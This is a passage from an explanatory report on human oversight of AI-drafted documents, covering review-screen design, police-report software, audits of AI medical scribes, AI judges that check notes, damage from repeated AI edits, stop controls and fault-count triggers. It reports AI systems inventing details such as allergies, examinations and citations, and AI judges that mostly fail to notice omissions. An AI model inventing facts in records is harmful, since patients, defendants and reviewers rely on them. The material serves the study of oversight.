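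The design adds work to every draft, including the good ones, so it makes most sense for a few facts that would do serious harm if they were wrong. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* recommends a less laborious option, testing from time to time how well operators decide without the system, but this recommendation is not an experimental finding.

### Equal effort and written reasons

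On many screens, approving a draft takes one click, while rejecting it means typing a correction or waiting for a new version. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of people writing with AI, concludes that the interface made accepting the AI's suggestions the easiest option.

Beck and colleagues tested this imbalance directly. Some of their workers could reject a wrong figure with one click, while others also had to type in the right one. Those who had to type made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures. They also rejected fewer correct ones, so accuracy was similar, at 68% with the extra step and 66% without it. The extra step would be a poor choice for a master production record, because a needless query takes a few minutes and a wrong temperature can ruin a batch.

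Requiring as many clicks to accept a suggestion as to reject it may not be enough to make people catch errors. Tao and colleagues gave students eight AI suggestions for improving their own writing. Four were deliberately flawed, including one that cited invented references. When students could accept the whole list at once, 32% did, and 31% still accepted all eight when they had to decide on each suggestion separately.

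Asking for reasons had a much larger effect. In a randomised comparison of 129 students, those who had to justify every decision accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, while those who only had to decide accepted 65%. Both groups accepted similar shares of the sound suggestions (86% with justification, 81% without). Both had also seen a note that AI content can include mistakes, so the note alone evidently had little effect.

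Many of the students' reasons were superficial. One student accepted the invented theory because extra evidence is "always nice", and some rejected every flawed suggestion with "Not really necessary". A professional with fifty drafts a day would probably start using stock phrases within a week. Among students who didn't accept every suggestion, writing reasons also raised the median time for the eight decisions from about two minutes to five, and part of the benefit may have come from taking longer.

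These two experiments suggest that a screen that asks for a reason to reject should also ask for a reason to approve, because otherwise reviewers can avoid work by approving. A request for the page and line where the reviewer found a figure would be harder to answer by rote than a request for a comment, though neither experiment tried this.

Reviewers also need a way to fix one line without throwing away the rest. In *OmniScribble* (2026), a small study of an AI animation tool, users made some repairs by hand because a new version could lose the parts they liked.

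### Axon's Draft One

Draft One, a tool from the US body camera company Axon, combines several of these features. It transcribes the audio from an officer's camera and drafts a police report from the transcript. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes the tool's safeguards, many of which are settings that each police department chooses.

When the audio lacks a necessary detail, Draft One may insert a bracketed prompt, and the officer can't submit the report until the prompt is gone. This is a good idea because it makes omissions visible, but it works only for gaps the software detects. EFF (2025), a US digital rights group, also points out that officers can quickly delete the prompts instead of filling them in.

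Departments can also have Draft One insert "obvious errors", which officers must remove before they can copy or submit the report. One of the guide's examples is a spy network of highly trained squirrels. An officer who removes such an error has at least skimmed the text, but might still miss a wrong street name, or a "yeah" that only meant "I'm listening" and appears in the report as a confession.

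These seeded errors don't produce a catch rate either. An officer who misses one is stopped and can go back to look for it. The audit entries listed in the guide record that an officer requested a draft and signed the acknowledgement, but not how many seeded errors the officer missed at first.

Another setting requires officers to change 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the words. Deleting words counts, and so does moving them around. An officer with an accurate draft therefore has to make pointless changes, and an officer with a faulty one can meet the target without touching the fault. (Several physicians in the Biro study did much the same when they edited a reply and left the error in.)

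Axon also displays the transcript and the recording beside the draft or one click away. But when a department creates a new user role, people in that role can by default read transcripts and use Draft One, but can't play the recording. Unless the department changes these permissions, they can't check the transcript against the recording.

The Boulder Police Department in Colorado acknowledges on its website that the drafts can contain mistakes, but says the safeguards ensure accuracy. Axon's guide gives no figures on how many ordinary errors officers catch. EFF reports that a bug let officers get around the safeguards at least three times.

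### Lost drafts and California's SB 524

EFF's main criticism in July 2025 was that Draft One did not keep its drafts. The original text disappeared when the officer closed the window, so nobody could later tell which words the software wrote. An Axon product manager said this was "by design", to spare police and prosecutors "disclosure headaches". A colleague compared Draft One to a word processor, since nobody expects an officer to save every version of a report. EFF replied that an AI-written report has two authors and should count as two records. EFF has the better argument, because without the original draft, a department can't find out how often its officers correct the software.

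California then made keeping the original a legal duty. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 524 on 10 October 2025, as reported in Police1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing*, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 524*, an archived copy of the text, sets out what police agencies must do when AI writes all or part of an official report:

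- name the AI program and state prominently that the report was written "fully or in part using artificial intelligence";
- have the officer who prepared the report sign to verify that they reviewed it and that its facts are true;
- keep the first AI draft for as long as the official report;
- keep an audit trail, for just as long, that identifies the person who used the AI and any footage it drew on.

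Axon's guide describes a feature, due in December 2025, that stores the original draft. It is off by default, so California departments need to switch it on. It doesn't store the edited versions in between, and SB 524 doesn't require them.

Comparing the first draft with the signed report will show what the officer changed, but someone can find what the officer missed only by going back to the recording. Even the recording may not settle where an error came from, because officers can type or dictate extra details before Draft One writes the report, and Axon logs that they did so but does not store the details. If the draft says that a suspect reached for his waistband and nothing in the footage supports it, the saved draft can't show whether the officer added that detail or the software made it up.

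### What a low override rate means

An organisation that keeps both versions can count how often its reviewers change or reject a draft. EDPS suggests override frequency as one measure of oversight, along with the rate at which reviewers detect errors. The first is much easier to collect than the second, and it is ambiguous on its own. If p is the share of drafts that are faulty, h the share of faulty drafts that reviewers override, and f the share of sound drafts that they override by mistake, the override rate is

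r = p·h + (1 − p)·f

Reviewers may change few drafts because the drafts are good or because they aren't paying attention. The physicians who changed about 8% of their AI-drafted reports appear to have been attentive and to have had good drafts. *OmniScribble* similarly warns against assuming that users who accept most proposals are passive, since its users did so but stepped in when a correction seemed worth the effort.

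A low rejection rate can mean that reviewers are missing errors. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* reports an audit of a random sample of 92 requests for default judgment in a Los Angeles court. Six had defects serious enough to rule out a judgment, but the court rejected none of the 92 on the requirements that the researchers audited. People there were reviewing creditors' filings, not AI drafts.

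Seeded errors separate the two explanations because the organisation knows how many it planted. The share that reviewers catch is an estimate of h. Suppose two offices each process 1,000 drafts, and in each office reviewers find 20 drafts with genuine errors. Each office also plants 50 errors in other drafts:

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine faulty drafts caught | 20 | 20 |
| Planted errors caught | 45 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
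| Estimated catch rate | 90% | 10% |
| Estimated faulty drafts (20 ÷ catch rate) | about 22 | 200 |
| Estimated faulty drafts released | about 2.2 | 180 |

Both offices have the same 2% rate of justified overrides, but Office B releases about 80 times as many faulty drafts. Office B's estimate is also much less certain, because catching 5 of 50 seeds is consistent with a true catch rate of about 3% to 22%, or between roughly 90 and 600 faulty drafts. It would need more seeds to narrow that range, but the results already show that its reviewers miss most errors.

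The calculation counts only justified overrides, so someone has to check whether each one was justified. The unaided law students were right only 30% of the time when they rejected a case over the balance owed, so counting all their rejections would have made the filings look far worse than they were.

The planted errors must also be about as hard to find as the real ones. Errors as obvious as a sentence about squirrels would give Office B a catch rate near 100%. Good planted errors copy those the organisation has found in its own drafts, including omissions, and appear rarely enough that reviewers don't start hunting for them. Someone has to remove every planted error before release, or the test puts a false statement into a regulated document. Planting them in copies that can't be released is safer, provided that reviewers can't tell the copies from real work.

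Researchers have used seeded errors to test professionals, including the physicians in the Biro study and the translators in *QE4PE*. In everyday work, seeding errors is so far only a recommendation. The EDPS advises organisations to do it regularly and record how accurately and quickly operators respond, but only where the test won't affect anyone's case or make the operators' own work worse.

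## How do silent errors differ from failures that show at once?

A visible failure stops the work, but work continues after a silent error until someone looks for it. If a master production record has no ingredient weights, the factory can't make the tablets, so somebody asks for a new draft. If one weight is wrong, the factory can still make the tablets, and nothing prompts anyone to check.

An organisation's error log tends to undercount silent errors. People report nearly every visible failure because it gets in their way, but a silent error enters the log only if someone finds it. A log with 40 garbled tables and two wrong doses doesn't show that wrong doses are rare, since people may not have been checking for them. If a software update then fixes the garbled tables, the log will look much better even if wrong doses have become more common.

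Whether a failure is silent also depends on the reader. Everyone notices a crash, but only someone who opens page 30 will see a garbled table there. A person who signs forty drafts in a row without reading them will miss almost every failure.

Designers can turn some silent errors into visible failures. For example, a clinic could set up its notes so that a doctor can't sign while the allergy field is blank. A missing entry would then stop the work, as long as the drafting system leaves the field blank when it has no answer.

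### Scoring failures by how hard they are to detect

Manufacturers often use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to decide which risks to deal with first. A team lists the ways a process can fail and ranks each one, usually from 1 to 10, for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. Multiplying the three ranks gives a risk priority number. The scores below are invented to illustrate the method:

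| | Garbled table | Missing allergy |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 3 | 9 |
| Frequency | 6 | 3 |
| Difficulty of detection | 2 | 8 |
| Risk priority number | 36 | 216 |

On severity and frequency alone, the two failures have fairly close scores of 18 and 27. Including difficulty of detection makes the missing allergy six times as high a priority as the other failure.

The usual objection is that ranks only show order. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad, so the product of the ranks has no clear meaning. The product can also put failures in the wrong order. A rare omission that could kill a patient might score 10 × 1 × 9 = 90, while a common formatting slip scores 2 × 10 × 5 = 100. A team can partly avoid this by addressing the most severe failures first, whatever their product.

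*From Process to Evidence* argues that lawyers can't judge how far to rely on an AI tool without knowing how often it fails, how badly, and how likely someone is to catch the failure in time. According to the paper, studies of legal AI have measured only how often particular tools failed at particular times.

Rates, unlike ranks, can sensibly be multiplied. Suppose 5% of notes have a garbled table and reviewers miss 1% of those, while 1% of notes omit an allergy and reviewers miss 70% of those. Out of 1,000 notes, on average 0.5 go out with a garbled table and 7 without the allergy. The missing allergy is one-fifth as common as the garbled table but gets past reviewers 14 times as often.

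Measuring detection matters because guesses about it can be badly wrong. A team would probably have rated the misspelled drug name in the Biro study as easy to detect, yet most of the physicians missed it.

### What three AI scribes got wrong

AI scribes, which draft clinical notes from consultations, produce many silent errors. In an audit completed in August 2026, Fox, Markham and colleagues ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes (*One note in three*, 2026). They found at least one verified failure in 177 of the 565 resulting notes (31.3%).

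An AI model first searched every note for errors in twelve ways and proposed 13,678 candidates, of which 5,898 passed a filter for importance. Two AI models from different companies then compared each remaining candidate with the transcript and tried to refute it, and a third model settled disagreements. This left 618 findings, which represented roughly 265 distinct errors because several searches often found the same one.

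Two of the three products recorded physical examinations for telephone calls. In one call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient but couldn't. The note still included an examination section describing the rash. A doctor who reads that note later will assume a colleague saw the rash. The audit found this kind of error in ten telephone consultations, but it doesn't give a rate because nobody had counted how many of the 142 consultations were by telephone.

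Other errors were just as easy to read past:

- A patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer about allergies, and the note recorded an aspirin allergy. Aspirin is an early treatment for a suspected heart attack, so a doctor who believed the note might withhold it.
- A clinician specified up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, and the note gave half that dose.
- A clinician proposed a thumb splint and immediately changed it to a wrist brace, but the note recorded the thumb splint as applied.
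- A heart tracing that the patient still had to book appeared in the note as done that day.

The aspirin case is a problem for the compulsory allergy field. If the scribe fills the field with an invented allergy, the doctor can sign, and a visible gap becomes a silent error. The scribes also invented details when patients' names were unclear. In one note, an inaudible name became "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug. Fox and colleagues didn't count how often the products left unknown details blank, so it isn't clear how common such inventions are. A compulsory field would be safer if the software could enter "not established" and the doctor then had to resolve it.

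The consultations were artificial. Actors played the patients in 57, another 45 were simulated American consultations, and the researchers wrote the other 40. The consultations the researchers wrote had lower error rates than the others, so they didn't raise the overall rate. The scribes also had no patient records, which in a real clinic might have supplied names and dates. Not counting the invented identities and dates, the share of notes with a failure falls to 24.8%.

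The study did not compare the drafts with notes written by doctors or measure how many of the errors a doctor would catch before signing. The 31.3% is therefore an error rate for drafts, and the rate for signed notes could be much lower. British regulation relies on that difference. Fox and colleagues explain that the clinician's review is why a scribe that summarises a consultation does not count as a medical device in Great Britain.

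### How the count depends on the standard

The audit's main figure depends heavily on how strict the checkers were. The researchers tested this on 115 of the notes, with 1,295 candidate errors, by changing the checking model or its instructions. The strict instruction was to reject a candidate error if there was any defensible reason to. The lenient one was to keep any candidate, even a minor one, that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record.

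| Who checked the candidates | Candidates upheld | Notes with at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| Model B, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models with a tiebreaker, strict (the audit's method) | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Model A, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The same notes can therefore have a failure rate of 28% or 97%. Even with identical strict instructions, switching to the other model doubled the share of notes with a failure.

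The strict count is probably too low. Two clinicians, one of them an author, checked separate samples without knowing which candidates the audit had upheld. They agreed with 32 of the 33 upheld findings they saw, but also judged all 13 rejected candidates to be real failures. However, their acceptance of 45 of the 46 candidates may reflect automation bias in the audit itself, a tendency to accept whatever a machine has flagged.

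Strictness also changes which errors appear common. Omissions made up 23.1% of the audit's findings, compared with 54% to 86% of errors in earlier audits. The checking models upheld 24.6% of candidates for invented content but only 6.1% of candidates for omissions. They could confirm an invention by looking for it in the transcript, but deciding whether a missing fact belonged in the note took judgement. In a sample of 40 rejected omissions, a quarter were rejected because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note.

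A vendor's error rate means little unless the buyer knows the standard used to measure it. Fox and colleagues also argue this, but they have a commercial interest in it because they did the study at Composo, which builds tools for evaluating AI. They used none of Composo's products in the audit, and they published their prompts and all 618 findings. They withheld the notes and the names of the three scribes, so outsiders can repeat the method on other products but can't check the reported figures.

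### AI judges and missing facts

Checking every note by hand is slow, so vendors often use an AI judge, a second model that compares the note with the transcript and reports problems. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a companion study from the same company, tested whether such judges notice omissions.

The researchers started with notes they had checked against the transcripts and corrected, then made copies with one error each. They removed a fact from 293 copies and added or altered one in 202. They then measured how often a judge scored the flawed copy below the clean original, counting a tie as half. A judge that guesses at random gets 0.5.

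Across eight designs, the judges scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on errors that added or altered something. They scored between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions, where the worst design did no better than chance.

In practice, the judge has to assess a single note without a clean original to compare it with. The best design that gave a numerical score flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the clean ones. Designs that asked for a yes-or-no answer on whether the note was accurate and complete flagged about 40% of the notes with an omission, but also about 32% of the clean ones.

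The likely reason is that the judge can search the transcript for an invented allergy but has no phrase to search for when the note leaves an allergy out. Telling the judge to check for completeness mostly made it flag more notes of both kinds. Asking it eight times and combining the answers helped slightly, and automatically rewriting the prompt brought no improvement that carried over to new notes.

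These results come mainly from one family of models with step-by-step reasoning switched off to save time and money. With reasoning on, one judge's score on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.67. A judge from a second model family flagged about 20% of notes with an omission and less than 4% of clean ones. Better models may therefore reduce the problem, but in both tests the judges were still much better at spotting additions and alterations than omissions.

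### Listing the facts first

The judges did better when they no longer had to answer the open question of whether anything was missing. Fox and colleagues built a system that works in four steps:

1. A model lists the clinically important facts in the transcript, without seeing the note.
2. A second model removes unsupported or repeated facts and grades the rest by severity.
3. The judge checks whether each fact is in the note.
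4. The system flags the note if any critical fact is missing.

When a note is scored by the share of facts it covers, one missing fact out of about 38 lowers the score by less than three percentage points, so a note that leaves out an allergy still scores high. In one test, flagging notes with low scores caught 7.6% of those with an omission, while flagging notes that missed any critical fact caught 20.6%, using the same judgements and with the same number of false alarms.

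The researchers also tested a single prompt for both listing and checking the facts, with the model's reasoning switched on.

| | Separate steps | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission that it flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Notes with a critical omission that it flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Clean notes that it flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What the reviewer receives | The missing fact and its severity | A score |

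In the audit, 15.4% of notes had a verified omission, which would be 154 in every 1,000 notes. If these detection rates applied, the separate steps would flag 38 of those 154 notes and 23 of the other 846. The single prompt would flag 57 of the 154 and 52 of the others. With either method, around 100 notes with an omission would reach the reviewer without a flag, and a reviewer who trusts the system may read those less carefully.

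The single prompt catches more errors, but its flag only indicates that something may be wrong. A flag that identifies a missing penicillin allergy takes seconds to check, so the more expensive system could save money overall if the reviewer's time is expensive enough.

Neither method works well when the missing fact also appears elsewhere in the note. Of 57 such notes, the separate steps flagged none and the single prompt flagged four. The omission could still matter even though the fact is in the note, because the surviving mention was nearly always under a different heading and a doctor in a hurry may read only the allergy list.

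The rates above also come from notes with one planted error each. On 261 notes from the scribe audit, the separate steps flagged 51.7% of notes with a verified omission and 22.4% of notes without a verified failure. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, respectively. Some of the apparent false alarms may be real omissions that the strict audit rejected. After the researchers reset the single prompt's threshold for these notes, it flagged 32.2% and 5.2%. A clinic would have to tune the threshold similarly on its own notes.

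Checking a note against a list of facts is also a poor way to find invented details, because the note can contain every fact on the list and still include an invented allergy. An organisation that uses the separate steps would need another judge to find them.

### Can a reviewer find an omission from the draft alone?

People may not share the AI judges' weakness with omissions. Fox and colleagues point out that the physicians in the Biro study caught omissions about as often as other errors. This is hard to reconcile with the argument in *From Process to Evidence* that reviewing a draft can't reveal an omission.

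In legal drafting, a lawyer can use a legal database to check whether a cited case exists and is quoted accurately. But if the draft leaves out a case that binds the court, the lawyer has no citation to check. The paper cites a New York judge who said that AI-generated filings tend to ignore binding decisions of the state's appeal courts, and who called this a major problem.

The paper also contrasts drafting with using software to sort documents for disclosure to the other side. The set of documents to be sorted is fixed, so a law firm can estimate what share of the relevant ones the software found. A legal brief has no comparable list of everything it should contain, so it is hard to say how much is missing.

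Since June 2026, New York judges have been able to adopt a model rule that requires anyone who uses AI for a court filing to review the filing carefully and make sure it contains no fabricated cases or statutes. But a lawyer who confirms that every cited case exists can still fail to notice that the filing omits the case that decides the dispute.

The physicians who noticed the missing ketoacidosis warning relied on what they already knew. So the draft alone isn't enough, but what the reviewer needs besides it can be much cheaper than doing the whole job again:

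| What is missing | What could reveal it |
|---|---|
| The instruction to sample the powder blend | A checklist of what every production record must contain |
| A warning that the symptoms could be an emergency | The reviewer's medical knowledge |
| An allergy that the patient mentioned once | The recording or transcript |
| A recent appeal decision that the lawyer hasn't read | New legal research |

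Only the last requires the lawyer to repeat the work. A checklist is the most dependable of the four, but it covers only what its author thought of. Knowledge is less dependable, as Purolea's missing process validation showed.

*From Process to Evidence* describes other options for a lawyer who can't feasibly repeat the research. She can do the research herself and use AI only for tasks she can check, such as shortening an argument she has already written. Or she can check what is practical, accept the remaining risk and sign. The second option is probably common, and her signature doesn't show which one she chose.

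### Damage from repeated edits

Silent errors can also build up when an AI system edits the same document many times. A production record may go through dozens of revisions, and a reviewer who checks only the passage that was supposed to change won't notice damage elsewhere.

Laban, Schnabel and Neville measured this in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (April 2026) with DELEGATE-52, a test that covers 52 kinds of professional document. Because it is difficult to know what the correct result of each edit should be, they used only edits that can be undone. For example, a model splits an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, and then, in a new session, merges the files back into one ledger in date order. If it makes no mistakes, the result matches the original.

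Each of these round trips counts as two edits, and the test chains ten of them. Software then compares the final document with the original. It ignores harmless changes, such as 0.2 kg in place of 200 g, but deducts points if the amount itself has changed.

After 20 edits, the three best models had lost an average of 25% of the content. The average for all 19 models was about 50%. (These are scores for how well the content survived, so a 25% loss doesn't mean that a quarter of the words were wrong.)

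| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 73.1% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% |

The models often completed a round trip almost perfectly and then lost 10 points or more in a single one. These large failures caused about 80% of the damage, although a steady loss of about 1.4% per edit would have produced the same 25% total. Only 38% of the test runs with Gemini 3.1 Pro had at least one large failure, so an organisation that tries out a few edits could easily conclude that the system is safe.

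Scores were lower for longer documents. After 20 edits, GPT 5.4 scored 91.4% on documents of about 750 words and 59.9% on documents ten times as long. A 40-page production record would usually be even longer. Giving models tools to read and write files and run code lowered scores slightly, although the tests used only a basic set-up.

Laban told IT Brew that DELEGATE-52 is meant to stress-test models and does not reflect business outcomes (*Microsoft says LLMs degrade documents during long workflows*). The test has models split and merge the same ledger repeatedly, which few people would do, and nobody checks the document between edits.

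The models in the test date from March 2026 or earlier, and newer ones probably do better. GPT-4o scored 14.7% after 20 edits, while GPT 5.4, released 16 months later, scored 71.5%. But editing still seems to be a weak point. *WordEval* (November 2026) tested eight AI systems on edits in Microsoft Word. Many struggled with single edits, and even the best did worse when it had to combine several. *WordEval* used artificial documents and didn't chain edits, so its scores can't be compared with DELEGATE-52's.

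A system can also leave a document inconsistent by changing too little. *EditPropBench* (2026) changed a fact in a scientific manuscript and checked whether AI editors updated the other passages that depended on it. The best system missed about 30% of the harder cases, where the dependent passage didn't simply repeat the old wording. In the tablet example, doubling the batch from 100,000 to 200,000 tablets raises the active ingredient from 5 kg to 10 kg. If the system updates the table of weights but leaves "5 kg" in the mixing instructions, each page looks fine on its own.

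Some of this damage is easy to detect. An AI executive quoted by IT Brew recommends checking the word count of documents that aren't supposed to change. That would catch deleted text, which was the main problem with the weaker models in DELEGATE-52. The best models mostly garbled content rather than deleting it, so the word count could stay about the same.

Software that marks every difference between two versions works better for small edits. If someone asked for a new drying temperature and the comparison also shows a change in the minimum yield, the reviewer knows where to look. The software is much less useful when an edit reorganises the whole document, because almost everything is marked as changed. Laban and colleagues found that models also did worst on this kind of edit. An accountant can still compare a ledger's totals before and after such an edit. A production record has some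 figures the firm can check in the same way, such as the sum of the ingredient weights, but its instructions have no total.

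## How should a stop control work, and what happens to documents already released?

A stop control for AI-drafted documents has to prevent new drafts and hold those already waiting for a signature. It can't affect documents that have already been released, and if the error is silent, dozens may be released before anyone notices.

### What to halt, and on whose word

| What stops | When it makes sense | What carries on |
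|---|---|---|
| One draft | The error looks like a one-off | All other drafting |
| A batch | Several drafts share a source, a template or a run | Drafting of other documents |
| A model version | Errors began after an update | Drafting with the previous version, if it is still available |
| All drafting | Nobody knows the cause, or it affects everything | Work by hand |

A reviewer who finds an error usually doesn't know its cause. A drying temperature of 60 °C instead of 50 °C could come from one misread line, or from an outdated report that the system used for the whole run. Holding the whole run at first is safer, because releasing a held draft an hour later is much easier than recalling one already released.

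In its May 2026 checklist, the EDPS recommends a formal "stop-the-line" mechanism that lets operators pause or halt the entire system when they suspect a systemic problem, without risk of reprisal. Operators don't have to prove the problem first. The EDPS also recommends an escalation procedure, with a tie-breaker, for disagreements between two overseers or between a person and a system that reports high confidence.

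One option is to let any reviewer pause the system and have a second person, who has no production target, confirm or lift the pause within a few hours. The system should stay paused until that person decides. Otherwise, a manager who disagrees with the reviewer can end the pause by delaying a reply.

### A safe state for half-finished documents

Stopping a document can itself cause harm, whereas a stopped factory press can't crush anyone. A claimant whose award letter is stuck in a queue gets no money, and a lawyer whose brief is frozen may miss the court's deadline. The AI Act's "safe state" therefore has to mean something different for each kind of document.

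If an approved version exists, it should usually stay in force. Suppose a firm halts drafting while the system is converting the tablet record from batches of 100,000 to 200,000. The factory can keep making batches of 100,000 from the approved record. The half-converted draft is dangerous because it may mix figures for the two batch sizes. The software should block anyone from signing it but shouldn't delete it, since investigators will need it to find the cause.

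New documents have no earlier version to fall back on. An emergency doctor needs to know immediately whether a patient is allergic to penicillin, so the safe state for an unfinished clinical note might be a few lines typed by the clinician, with the AI draft marked as unchecked. For a decision to cut someone's benefits, a sensible default is to keep paying until a person decides, although the office may then have to recover some of the money.

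In every case, the stop also has to turn off any automatic sending, and someone needs a list of the held documents sorted by deadline.

### Working by hand and starting again

Suppose an office sends 100 letters a day with AI and its staff can write 30 a day without it. A five-day halt leaves 350 letters unwritten. If the office can manage 120 a day after the restart, it needs 17 or 18 working days to catch up. Managers will want faster reviews during that time, just after the system has failed. The EDPS recommends a maximum workload for each shift, and an office needs that limit more when it has a backlog.

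Staff may also be out of practice. The EDPS cites the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, in which the autopilot disengaged and the pilots, who relied on automation, lacked the training to fly the plane manually. Mistakes in a benefits letter are far less dangerous, but someone who has only reviewed letters for two years may write slowly and may have forgotten what a letter must contain. The EDPS recommends occasional tests without the system, which would give staff some practice.

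Restarting a system should be harder than stopping it. Whoever approves a restart should know what caused the fault and should have seen the repaired system handle the documents it got wrong before. If the repair is a new model version, the EDPS advises organisations to re-evaluate their oversight procedure too, because the reviewers' training may no longer fit the system. A regulator may also want to be involved. In *Warning Letter 320-26-58* (2026), FDA asked Purolea to notify it before making drugs again.

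An organisation should not restart every system it stops. According to the EDPS, a system that needs frequent human intervention to work correctly should stay out of production until the organisation has dealt with the underlying risks.

### Why reviewers don't use the power they have

The EDPS gives several reasons why people with formal authority to intervene hold back. They fear the consequences if the system turns out to have been right. They defer to its apparent expertise when the data are complex. Many organisations also give no clear guidance on when to intervene, so people aren't sure they are allowed to.

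Targets can have the same effect. Australia's Robodebt scheme compared tax records with the incomes welfare recipients had declared, and sent debt notices when they differed. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but management rewarded volume, and many employees processed them without proper review. The EDPS also cites field experiments in hiring and lending with 1,400 professionals, who tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The AEPD adds that an organisation may limit how many decisions a person can dispute, or discourage questions about a system because it has invested in it.

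A reviewer also has a personal incentive not to stop the system, because everyone will know who did it if the stop was unnecessary, but probably nobody will ever find out if she lets a silent error through. A promise of no reprisal therefore has to cover honest stops that turn out to be unnecessary, since those are most likely to get her into trouble.

The EDPS also warns against scapegoating the operator when something goes wrong. It recommends a root-cause analysis, which looks for underlying reasons such as poor procedures or too many alerts. This matters for stops as well as errors, because people who expect blame are less likely to report what they have seen.

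The EDPS recommends writing the power to override into the reviewer's task description, so that it is clear they may use it. The power may still go unused for years. An organisation can run a drill in which a reviewer halts the system on an ordinary working day, and see how long the halt takes and whether anyone complains.

### A trigger based on counting faults

An agreed trigger takes some of the pressure off the reviewer, who no longer has to justify a stop personally. Suppose 1% of documents are normally faulty and an organisation thoroughly checks a random sample of 100 each week. If faults occur independently, the chance of finding five or more is

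P(X ≥ 5) = 1 − Σ C(100, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(100−k), summed over k = 0 to 4

If faults average one a week, the chance of five or more in a single week is 0.34%, or about once in five and a half years. When that happens, something has probably changed.

A lower trigger catches more real problems but also causes more false stops:

| Faults in 100 that trigger a stop | Chance of a false stop (1% faulty) | Chance of a stop if 3% are faulty | If 5% are faulty | If 10% are faulty |
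|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 7.9% | 58% | 88% | 99.8% |
| 4 or more | 1.8% | 35% | 74% | 99% |
| 5 or more | 0.3% | 18% | 56% | 98% |

The five-fault trigger works well when the system collapses but is slow to detect a moderate decline. If the fault rate tripled to 3%, the organisation would take five or six weeks on average to notice.

With the three-fault trigger, a healthy system would stop about four times a year. Suppose there is a 2% chance in any week that the fault rate has jumped to 5%. Only about 18% of stops at three or more faults would then be justified, compared with 77% of stops at five or more. A drug company might accept so many unnecessary stops, because a wrong master record can ruin several batches while a day's delay costs little. A hospital might not, if patients have to wait in bed for discharge papers.

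Instead of choosing between the two, the organisation can hold its drafts after three faults, check another 100 documents, and halt the system only if it finds three more. A healthy system would fail both checks in about 0.6% of weeks, while one with a 5% fault rate would fail both about 78% of the time. This approach detects the faulty system much more often than the five-fault trigger does, with only slightly more false stops. In about one normal week in thirteen, the organisation would have to do the extra checking and hold its drafts briefly.

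These figures assume that the checkers find every fault in the sample. If they find only 40%, a true fault rate of 5% looks like 2%, and the five-fault trigger stops the system in only about 5% of weeks. The organisation should base its trigger on the number of faults its checkers normally find, and use seeded errors to estimate how many they miss. Checkers who find 40% of faults would find an average of 0.4 in a normal week, so a three-fault trigger would cause a false alarm in only 0.8% of normal weeks.

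Counting faults also has limits as a stop rule. One invented allergy or wrong dose is enough reason to hold every draft that might share the error, whatever the week's total. If all five faults come from the same outdated report, they aren't independent, and halting only the documents based on that report may be enough.

### How many faulty documents go out first

Audits of released documents can find errors only after release. The EDPS points out that people may already have suffered harm by the time a sample reveals an error, if it does at all.

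Suppose 1% of documents carry a silent error and auditors check a random 10%, the sampling rate that the EDPS gives as an example in its checklist. If p is the share of documents with an error, a the share audited, and h the share of errors that the auditors catch, then each document has a chance p·a·h of leading to a discovery. On average, the first discovery comes after 1/(p·a·h) documents, of which 1/(a·h) are faulty:

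| | Auditors catch every error | Auditors catch 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Documents released before the first discovery, on average | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| Faulty documents among them | 10 | 25 |
| Working days, at 50 documents a day | 20 | 50 |
| Documents released in the unluckiest 5% of cases | about 3,000 or more | about 7,500 or more |

(The faulty documents include the one that the auditors find. If the audit takes place two weeks after release, another 500 documents will have gone out, about five of them faulty.)

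The number of faulty documents released before the first discovery does not depend on the error rate p. If errors are ten times rarer, the first discovery takes ten times as long, but ten faulty documents still go out before it with a perfect audit, or 25 with a poor one. Better drafts reduce the damage per month, but the organisation still has about as many documents to withdraw when it finds the problem. To reduce that number, it has to audit more documents or catch more of the errors in the ones it audits.

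An organisation should therefore search for other silent errors as soon as it confirms one. If it waits until it has found five, it will have released about 50 faulty documents, or 125 with the weaker auditors.

### Tracing the same fault in other documents

Which documents to check depends on what caused the error. If the system misread an outdated report, every document based on that report is suspect, whichever model wrote it. If the errors began with a model update, the drafts from the new version are suspect. A change to the prompt, the standing instruction that tells the system how to write a document, could affect everything drafted since.

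To separate these groups, an audit trail needs to record the model version, the prompt and the version of each source, as well as who signed and when. If a firm has released 2,000 records and 15 of them used the outdated report, checking those 15 at 20 minutes each takes five hours. Without a record of the sources, the firm has to check all 2,000, which takes about 670 hours. It would still be wise to check a few records outside the suspect group, in case the firm has the cause wrong.

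Someone has to compare each suspect document with the right source. Searching the text for "60 °C" isn't enough, because the outdated report may have led to a different wrong figure in each document.

The organisation then has to tell the people who relied on the faulty documents, so it needs to know who received them and which later documents copied from them. The notice should identify the error and the decisions it could have affected. The organisation also needs to review those decisions, even if the people affected haven't complained. Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to appeal a denial, so an organisation that waits for appeals will leave most wrong decisions in place.

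### Deloitte's report to the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review its Targeted Compliance Framework, an IT system that automatically penalises job seekers who miss their obligations. The resulting report was close to an audit of whether the penalties followed the law, and the government relied on it, although it was not a regulated document in the way a drug record is.

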